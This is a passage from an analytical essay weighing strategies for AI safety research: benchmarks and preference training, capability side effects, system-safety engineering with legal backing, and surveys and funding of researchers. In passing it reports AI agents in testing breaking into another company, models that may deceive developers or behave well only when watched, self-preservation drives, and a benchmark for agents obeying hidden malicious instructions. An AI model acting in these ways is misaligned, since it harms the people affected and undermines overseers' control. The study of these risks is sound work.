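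The same selection can happen to ideas inside a company. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety experts. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety. The other has a theory that, read generously, might permit racing, and the company adopts that theory as policy.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher who faces a hard problem may see nowhere to start, turn back to an easier one within seconds, and find a justification afterwards. He blames this partly on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He thinks the usual science undergraduate lacks the technical knowledge to make progress on the hard problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physicist with a doctorate, and keep them mostly apart from the existing field. Hendrycks and Woodside advised nearly the opposite. A benchmark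 with a clear score and plenty of room for improvement is ideal for attracting Bob, but if Wentworth is right, it attracts him to the wrong problem.

However, his selection model doesn't show that researchers are working on the wrong problems. Wentworth himself says that the easy problems could turn out to be the important ones, and the model would work the same way. He relies on earlier essays, including Soares's, for the claim that the easy problems aren't important.

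Soares had little more faith in preparing ideas for a crisis. In 2022, when the world had just been through a pandemic, he suggested that anyone who expected governments to coordinate on AI after a warning should first get them to coordinate on pandemic preparedness. He thought that even if governments did act on AI, officials couldn't tell real solutions from bad ones.

These critics have not become more hopeful about mainstream work since then. In January 2025 Wentworth criticised research on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may be working against their developers. He thought disaster was more likely to come from developers using AI to produce safety solutions that look right but aren't. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that calls for an international halt to the development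 of superhuman AI, which in their view better safety tools cannot replace.

### Whether the easier work is wasted

Advocates can answer that they offered the mainstream strategy as one part of a wider effort. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended backing several kinds of research. An image recognition specialist who takes up anomaly detection would probably not have worked on MIRI's mathematics otherwise. Soares also endorsed other people's work on problems he considered less central. For example, he strongly supported interpretability research, although he expected it mostly to help some other plan.

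Whether mainstream work displaces harder work depends on who would have done the harder work. Soares counted perhaps three to six people doing the kind of foundational research he favoured at MIRI, and expected it to take them about a century at the previous decade's pace. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, found it plausible that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in total. In a field that small, a few dozen graduates choosing one topic over another could matter a lot. But MIRI itself may also have put graduates off foundational research. One reader who largely agreed with Wentworth replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* that MIRI had invented much of this research and then more or less declared defeat, and that this had convinced many people the whole approach was hopeless.

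Christiano instead replies that working with real systems corrects mistakes in theory. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) he recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties of doing so. OpenAI's first project on preference training was surprisingly successful, and much earlier safety research turned out to address problems that preference training could already solve. Experiments also corrected Christiano's own expectation that more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, would start working on fairly small language models. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size.

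Yudkowsky could accept all of this and answer that the corrections came from systems too weak to hurt anyone. Christiano disagrees with him mainly about timing. He thinks almost all the arguments for disaster apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. If today's methods work on systems slightly more capable than people, those systems could help with the next step. Christiano thinks the existing arguments make it plausible that AI systems will deceive their developers despite simple countermeasures, but can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, because researchers can observe the problems in them.

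Advocates also hope that people trained on small problems will move to hard ones. Christiano made such a move in 2021, when he left OpenAI to return to theory after several years of building things, but he had gone into preference training because of the harder problems behind it. The people Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to attract would arrive without that motive, so his example is weak evidence that they would do the same.

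Two readers reviewed Wentworth's essay about a year later and disagreed about its value. One thought that he was wrong about the technical background of the people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The other found his account of the incentives insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. None of the three counted how many people had moved from easier problems to harder ones.

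### When a safer model is just a more capable one

Hendrycks accepts that safety research can also backfire by advancing capabilities. A researcher may improve a model's safety score by making the model more capable overall, a side effect known as a capabilities externality. The model may then cause fewer accidents, but it may also be more dangerous if misused or harder to control.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use three models to explain the problem. Model B has a better safety score than model A, the starting point, but the same general ability. Model C improves on A in both. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that ordinary models gain one point of safety for each point of ability.

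| Model | General ability | Safety score | Score expected at that ability | Gain beyond expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

C's safety score is only the usual one for a model of its general ability, and the field would have reached it anyway as models improved. A paper that reported only safety scores would still present B and C as equal successes. The gain beyond expectation is S − E(G), where S is the safety score, G is general ability and E(G) is the usual safety score at that ability.

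Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure both safety and general ability. For example, a paper on anomaly detection should report how well the method detects anomalies and how it affects the model's accuracy on ordinary images. They advise more cautious researchers to choose methods that leave general ability almost unchanged. They also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which shouldn't be taken literally. In the table, dividing safety by ability gives 0.86 for A and 0.88 for C, but this slight improvement reflects only the choice of scale.

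A researcher can aim to improve anomaly detection without making an image classifier more accurate, even though more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. Separating safety from general ability is harder for other goals. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which is a gain in ability, or making it more honest about what it already knows. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on honesty and on calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

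They also disagree with researchers who say they must build more capable systems to study the dangers, arguing that many safety problems don't require such systems and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. They are just as sceptical of companies that say they need to win the race because they have the best intentions. They doubt that anyone can reliably stay ahead of the whole field, and think the money might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

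The rule to measure both safety and capabilities catches a method that makes a model smarter but misses one that makes a model easier to sell, which was Critch's complaint about robustness research. Model B passes the test perfectly even if its better safety score brings in the money to train a bigger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the possibility that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier releases, which even an honest pair of scores wouldn't show, but they treat it mainly as something to guard against later.

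Researchers have since measured how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks track general ability, which is one way to detect safetywashing (presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety).

### The dispute over preference training

Preference training is the most disputed case. Hendrycks and Mazeika used it as an example of a safety goal that can advance capabilities, because users prefer smarter models and training a model to please them may make it more capable. They would rather train models on lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge.

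Christiano defended his own work on preference training in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that researchers can't study the harder problems of supervising AI until someone has built the simple version, and that several more ambitious methods use the same parts. He also argued that if researchers had avoided preference training, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

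He guessed that his work on preference training and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which at 0.3% is about three days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He thought preference training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano replied that people had been impressed by a free chat window and by earlier progress they hadn't noticed, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as preference training.

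When Habryka and Christiano compared numbers, they found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly into building advanced AI than most investment did. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and preference training accounts for only part of its effect.

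Other readers looked for a direct comparison between models with and without full preference training. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other with full preference training. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without full preference training, and Habryka concluded that the method determined whether a product could be sold. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since other models without preference training didn't repeat themselves as much. Sydney was a poor test of the method because outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it.

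Another reader argued that if others would have developed preference training anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most science only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. He is right that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits, but his answer applies equally to both. If companies would soon have developed the method, the harm of developing it early is small, and so is the benefit, unless safety researchers made unusually good use of the extra time. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research hadn't worked on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and studied something else.

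By 2026 each side had some evidence in its favour. Christiano had expected preference training to become more important commercially and to fix basic misbehaviour while leaving harder problems open. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes roughly that situation. More capable models do better on several measures of safety, including following their developers' written rules, but the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes, and the models still aren't fully robust against people who try to make them misbehave. The same essay reports exponential growth in ability and revenue, which fits Habryka's fear of a commercial race, but it doesn't show how much of that growth came from preference training.

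Since OpenAI's o1, much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program, rather than human preferences, can check the answer. This makes preference training look less essential to capability than it did in 2023. But Christiano says that his colleagues had to build a lot of software to train large language models with human feedback. A company that already has such software, and people who can use it, may find the next kind of reinforcement learning easier.

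*What just happened?*, a later history of the field, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned the idea of "alignment research" towards making models more capable. Preference training is only one way this could happen. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raised the same worry about OpenAI's plan to build AI assistants for safety researchers. An assistant that can help the safety team can probably also help the much larger effort to build advanced AI, and may well help it more. This worry is more pressing now that companies have begun using AI to speed up their own AI development.

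### Evidence that would separate the views

The good behaviour of today's models is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks. Soares said in 2022 that his view did not predict that language models would have trouble learning to answer ethical questions. Suppose an optimist gave a 90% chance that models would become better behaved as they became more capable, and a pessimist gave 80%. After seeing this happen, a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should favour the optimist's by only 9 to 8.

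Seeing what happens to safety methods when models improve suddenly would be more informative. Yudkowsky expects many safety properties to fail at about the same time when capabilities rise rapidly. Several methods failing together would support his view, while methods that kept working on the next generation of models, even when those models could detect that they were being tested, would be some evidence against it. No such test can cover the step he fears most, because a failure there would be irreversible.

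Researchers can also deliberately create a dangerous problem in a small model and see whether their methods solve it. Christiano was particularly keen on such experiments. Yudkowsky agrees that these experiments help if researchers foresee all the important problems, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems, but he doubts researchers will do all three.

The claim that the field drifts towards easier questions is simpler to check, because it is about what researchers work on. Someone could follow researchers who began with safety benchmarks and see what they were working on five years later and which grants their funders had renewed. If many had moved on to problems that Soares or Wentworth considers central, the mainstream strategy would look much better as a way to train researchers.

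Checking whether safety research speeds up AI would require knowing how a safety method affects a model's general ability and whether it changes release dates. Researchers can publish the effect on ability. Evidence about release dates is mostly in companies' own records, which might show that a company delayed selling a model until it had a particular safety method.

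## The case for established safety engineering backed by law

Engineers who study accidents in aircraft, reactors and hospitals want AI developers to adopt the safety methods of those industries instead of inventing their own from nothing. They expect most developers to do so only when a law, a court or a customer leaves them little choice. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) name both Hendrycks and Yudkowsky among those who wrongly treat AI as too new for traditional safety methods. That is a little unfair to Hendrycks, who borrowed some of his arguments from aircraft safety. Their main complaint is that benchmarks and better-behaved models improve only one part of a system, while accidents come from the system as a whole.

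### Safety belongs to the whole system

System safety began in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s, when machines became too complex for engineers to make safe by checking one part at a time. Nancy Leveson of MIT, its best-known theorist, argues that accidents come from the way people, incentives and machines interact. She holds that nobody can tell whether a part is safe without knowing who will use it, for what, and under what pressures.

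Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the plane larger engines to compete with a new Airbus, and added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and the software pushed the nose down as designed until the pilots lost control. Before the first crash, most pilots didn't know the software existed. Boeing had argued to regulators that a similar system worked well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways.

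*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the problems that the US House of Representatives found behind the faulty sensor and the badly designed software. Boeing was under financial pressure to keep up with Airbus, made wrong assumptions about the technology and the pilots, concealed problems, had conflicts of interest with the authorities, and had too much influence over its regulator. An engineer who tested the software only against its specification would have missed all of these problems.

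Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples of the difference. A face recognition system can identify people very reliably and still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because crews update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

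The same reasoning casts doubt on estimates that simply multiply the failure rates of safeguards. Suppose an AI company has a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests and a human reviewer who misses 1% of whatever the filter lets through. The company calculates that one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. But on one day in ten, staff rushing to launch a product switch the filter off and skip the reviews. Overall, about 10% of dangerous requests then succeed, a thousand times as many as the company calculated. The estimate is wrong because the same deadline can remove both safeguards, even though they work as well as before when staff use them.

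Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, found this pattern in real accidents. They took categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and looked for cases that fitted them. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber already had a technical safeguard against inattentive drivers. Its managers could review what drivers had been doing, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the US, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

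### Why safety culture is hard to build

The idea of safety culture owes much to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which several investigations blamed habits and attitudes as well as equipment. In a 2023 paper, the policy researcher David Manheim examined whether AI companies could build such a culture. He saw several obstacles: people in AI disagree about which risks matter most, they have few standard safety practices, and any organisation finds it hard to change its culture. He thinks outside audits work best at companies that already take safety seriously, though at others they may at least make the problem public.

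Pressure to move quickly is another obstacle. Kroll and colleagues describe how the Soviet leadership's demand for new power stations led the nuclear industry to ignore hazards. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, which left the late shift facing a danger it didn't recognise. Kroll and colleagues see similar pressure in AI companies, which talk of a race, replace models quickly and reward staff for releases.

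Employees may also keep quiet about problems. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, listed the usual reasons at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025): strict hierarchies, fear of looking incompetent and fear of seeming negative. Another speaker, Cristina Banks, warned that a company that rewards people for having no accidents may get fewer reports rather than fewer accidents. A law could have the same effect if it punished every company that reported a problem. In aviation, people who report hazards have some protection.

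A company can't solve this just by appointing an official critic. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but because of pressure at NASA and its contractor, the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object is not enough. The organisation has to agree beforehand that certain objections will stop a launch, so that managers don't reargue the question each time. Without such an agreement, people can use a safety tool without being bound by its results.

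### When companies accept the cost of safety

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies in most industries behave this way until someone penalizes them for it. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but over decades, and people can remain in control of it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, superhuman species and regard a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own goals as speculative.

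Narayanan and Kapoor point to American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early airlines, where companies competed by neglecting safety. Customers couldn't judge how safe a product was, and other people bore much of the harm. They say this competition ended when regulation made companies bear the costs, through inspections, liability or honest labels. Liability would have the same effect on the developer that turned down the $20 million safety tool.

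Narayanan and Kapoor's main AI example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause commercial success, while companies also faced the threat of losing a licence. But they compare only four companies and leave the fate of one, Tesla, open. Better technology might also explain both fewer crashes and higher sales.

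They admit that social media went differently. People know which company made a car that hits someone, but nobody can easily show that a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed, and regulators have been slow to act. Some harms from AI will be equally hard to trace.

Raji and Dobbe cite Netflix as an example of a company changing its plans because of the law. Netflix had released records of what its customers watched so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations. Customers sued under the unusually strong protection that American law gives to video rental records, and Netflix cancelled the follow-up contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so otherwise, and note that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, have changed company decisions much less.

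Buyers can refuse a product too, though they may refuse late. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool, built with IBM's Watson, to recommend treatments. It relied on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred it from using patients' records, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient, and the project ended.

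The normal-technology view has a gap when harm occurs before a product reaches any customer. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want governments to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes their position as a middle ground between computer security and AI safety. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. One control Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2025, giving a system only the access it needs, makes as much sense on a test computer as in a bank, but a law that applied only to finished products wouldn't require it during testing.

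### The seat belt

Kroll and colleagues adapted their title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about American cars. Nader argued that car design contributed to crashes, which carmakers blamed on drivers and roads. Seat belts are a good test of what law adds, because the belts themselves, the legal duty to install them and the legal duty to wear them came at different times.

American carmakers offered lap belts as an optional extra in the 1950s. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern belt that crosses both the lap and the chest, and Volvo let other companies use the patent. US law required seat belts in new passenger cars from 1 January 1968. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only about 14% of people in front seats were wearing them in 1984.

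That year the US government announced that it would require automatic protection, such as airbags, unless enough states made people wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to campaign for belt laws. New York's was the first state law to take effect, in December. By 1987 more than half the states had one, and NHTSA's figure for belt use had risen to 42%. In 2023 it was about 92%. The early figures come from a survey of 19 cities and the latest from a national survey, so they aren't exactly comparable. Publicity and police campaigns also helped. Still, belt use tripled in three years, after barely one person in seven had adopted the belt in the previous sixteen years.

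Advocates of research can fairly say that Congress could not have required seat belts if engineers hadn't already designed them. That fits Critch's argument that a working solution makes a demand harder to refuse. The other side can reply that most people didn't wear seat belts, even though the belts were cheap, proven, already in their cars and would have protected their own lives. An AI developer has less reason than a driver to use a safety tool, since many of the people the tool protects are strangers.

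A law that makes a developer run a test doesn't make it act on the result, just as requiring seat belts in cars doesn't make people wear them. Forcing people to use a tool can also backfire. Under a federal rule, many 1974 cars wouldn't start until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated this, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the feature.

AI safety tools are harder to regulate than seat belts, partly because few of them stay useful for as long. A seat belt from 1968 protects people in much the same way as a new one. It is also harder for a regulator to see whether a company's managers ignored a warning than for a police officer to see whether a driver is wearing a seat belt.

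### Where AI differs from aircraft

Safety engineers normally check a system against a specification, a description of what it should do. Nobody can write a complete one for a chatbot that people use for tax advice, medical questions and programming. Leveson warned long before chatbots that the worst problems arise "when nobody understands what the software should do". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on nuclear systems before AI, proposed in 2023 that developers define the setting in which an AI system will operate and assess its risks there. A hospital could then examine a model that only summarises patients' notes. Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many dangerous settings he would use simpler systems or no AI at all. Both approaches are reasonable for a hospital, but they are less useful to a company whose whole business is a general-purpose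 model.

Developers also replace models every few months. If certification took a year and a developer replaced its model every four months, the certified model would be three versions out of date. Regulators could instead certify the company's procedures, which change more slowly. Kroll and colleagues add that large internet services change constantly and still rarely fail, partly because their managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept before delaying new features. That works because outages cost those companies money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure to be safe has to come from outside the company.

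Rules can also entrench bad practice. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, "high-risk", because an insurer may use AI to refuse a claim or merely to read a scanned form. They also warn that laws dividing decisions into automated and not automated would discourage companies from trying better kinds of human oversight. Dobbe worries because technology companies dominate the bodies that write the detailed standards under the EU AI Act. Kroll and colleagues describe companies that produce the documents a rule requires without reducing any risk.

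These doubts divide the people who favour established methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think rules made in advance suit AI poorly, because it is hard to know the risks before people use a system. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, counts screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software as part of resilience. They concede that the US government has been bad at this kind of work. Such weaknesses limit a strategy that depends on governments, just as the incentives of academic publishing limit one that depends on researchers.

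The deepest objection is that nobody could learn from the irreversible catastrophe that people such as Yudkowsky fear. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) expects AI to follow the same path, with early inspections growing stricter as failures accumulate. Safety engineers do try to find hazards before an accident, but their predictions are most convincing where they resemble accidents that people have already investigated, and a superhuman system might fail in new ways. Kasirzadeh's better answer is that institutions built for today's failures would also be useful against larger ones. That is plausible for organisations that can inspect a company or stop a release, but much less certain for the particular tests they use.

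### What has to come first

Safety engineers and advocates of mainstream research agree on more than Kroll and colleagues suggest. Both want work to begin before a crisis and value safety culture, but they disagree about what should come first. Hendrycks and Woodside expected safety to become a norm after many researchers had taken up well-defined problems. Kroll and colleagues question the use of a voluntary test if managers routinely release products that fail it. They would first decide who can stop a release, then which tests that person needs.

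The right order probably depends on whether a tool exists. Developers already know how to limit an AI system's access to other computers and keep records of what it does. If they neglect these measures, another benchmark won't help much, but a legal duty might. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers. Until someone finds one, lawmakers could forbid the release of such models, but they couldn't specify what developers should install.

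## What has drawn researchers to safety work, and whether their benchmarks measure safety

Finding a reliable way to detect deceptive models depends partly on how many people work on the problem. Estimates of that number vary widely because people define safety research differently.

In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, estimated that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety. It counted roughly 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, using a broad definition that included work on fairness, explanations and reliability. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the growth of AI safety, instead counted staff at organisations that explicitly work on it. In 2025 he estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

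The two estimates cover largely different people. The 30,000 papers average 5,000 a year, or about 17 for each of the 300 technical staff McAleese counted in 2022, so most must come from researchers outside that count. Many of those researchers may not think of themselves as working on safety. Mainstream researchers already do most safety research under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, while McAleese's definition limits it to a small group of specialists. The number of papers can also grow without anyone changing what they do, if researchers start to describe their reliability work as safety.

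### What AI researchers know and think about safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics and about 9% were safety researchers. A third had at most heard the name of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. For instrumental convergence it was 63%. This is the idea that systems with very different final goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

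About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and people can hold that idea without knowing the term.

Most respondents viewed safety work favourably, though that doesn't mean they would do it themselves. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AI that surpasses the best human scientists is too far away to worry about.

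Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the evidence that unfamiliarity causes scepticism is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry about the risks. People who already worry also have more reason to read about the subject.

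Field tried to change participants' minds by having each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a modest test of persuasion, but the result fits Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to offer researchers good problems before trying to convince them of the danger.

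Larger surveys suggest that concern has grown a little. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023 it asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

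The median doubled while the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double if a fairly small group moves from 5% to 10%. About a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and Field's response rate was similar, so both surveys may over-represent people interested in the subject.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the danger at 40% to 60%, but neither this audience nor specialists in AI risk represent mainstream researchers. Specialists are also more worried than the average AI researcher. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts in AI risk assessed 24 kinds of risk. They thought that without further action, 18 of the 24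 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths.

In the most recent poll, from early October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, though nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping development. This may well be the same poll, with the higher figure including those who wanted to stop.

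DailyAI reported that about 70% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But a researcher can want more safety research while hoping that someone else will do it. Learning what makes people do it themselves requires looking at when they started and what they gained.

### Usefulness came before worry

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who initiated the Statement on AI Risk, published a history in 2026 of how the field changed its mind about AI safety. He had expected the strange, fundamental problems of AI safety to attract curious scientists, and was surprised by how few came. At conferences he often met students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors considered it a waste of time.

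According to Krueger, interest surged from about 2020 because of language models. GPT-3 could already do many of the things people now use chatbots for, but only with a skilled user. Getting a model to do what its user wanted had become an obvious technical problem, and solving it was worth a lot of money. Researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem now took it for granted, but still dismissed existential risk. Krueger had mixed feelings about this success because he thought the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy.

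He describes a second change in 2021 and 2022, when researchers, including some with longer careers than his, began telling him that they feared human extinction. They had seen how well the models worked, and some asked him what they should do.

Krueger's evidence is mostly his own memory of conversations, and anyone frightened by AI had a good reason to seek him out. It is plausible, though, that researchers took up alignment because it was useful and then began to worry because AI had improved. That sequence is awkward for the mainstream strategy because neither step required anybody to promote safety.

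Advocates of safety work may still have mattered in ways Krueger's account doesn't emphasize. Commercial demand can explain why preference training spread, but the method was ready when companies needed it partly because people such as Christiano had developed it with safety in mind. Advocates had also chosen to present safety to academics without mentioning existential risk, as Hendrycks did in 2021.

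### Prizes, grants and free software

Advocates have tried to recruit researchers directly by offering prizes. In 2022, a safety workshop at NeurIPS offered $100,000, half for the best papers and half for analyses of how research bears on existential risk. The Center for AI Safety then ran SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes. In 2025, the center announced eight winners, and Cybench was one of three that received the top prize of $50,000.

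SafeBench doesn't deserve full credit for Cybench's success, because the US government was already using Cybench months before SafeBench announced its winners. The chance of a prize may have encouraged Cybench's designers, but the award didn't lead to the government's use. AgentDojo, another top winner, tests whether an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as sending messages) obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Companies that sell agents have their own reasons to care about such attacks.

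Governments have spent more. In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe learning systems. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has long funded work on existential risk. Britain's institute opened a programme in 2024 to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which had £15 million from several partners and offered grants of up to £1 million. These sums are large for a university research group, though they are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies invest in AI.

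Governments have also brought researchers together to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists priorities agreed by dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies, and by people from governments and civil society. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Such a list may help newcomers choose a topic and justify it to sceptical reviewers, but it doesn't fund researchers' salaries.

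In May 2024 the British institute also released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. Inspect gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools in an isolated environment, scores the results and keeps a record. Without it, each research group would have to build much of this itself.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a small example of how such software can spread. Five independent researchers, working outside government and the large AI companies, compared several safety benchmarks for agents. They used Inspect for one of these, AgentHarm, because its official version runs on Inspect. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Inspect made their work easier, but they had already chosen a safety topic, so the example doesn't show that Inspect attracted them to it. Better evidence of recruitment would be researchers who picked up Inspect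 for ordinary testing and then began using the safety tests that others had written for it.

### Separating promotion from commercial demand

The total amount of money awarded is weak evidence of whether the grants changed anyone's career. Suppose a funder ranks 100 applicants and funds the top 20. Those ranked 21st to 30th are probably much like those ranked 11th to 20th, except that they didn't get a grant. If 60% of the funded ten were still working on safety five years later, but only 30% of the unfunded ten were, the grants probably caused much of the difference. If the figure was 60% for both groups, the funder had paid for work that people would have done anyway. A funder that kept its rankings could make this comparison with little extra work, though with groups of ten it would need to combine several rounds of grants.

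Comparing topics would also help distinguish the effects of promotion from those of commercial demand. Commercial demand should increase research mainly on problems that lose customers, such as chatbots that ignore instructions, and less on problems with no obvious market, such as recognising a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching. Advocates have promoted both kinds. If the unprofitable topics also grew quickly at universities with no previous interest in them, soon after prizes and grants appeared, promotion would be a good explanation. If only the profitable ones grew, Krueger's account would look stronger.

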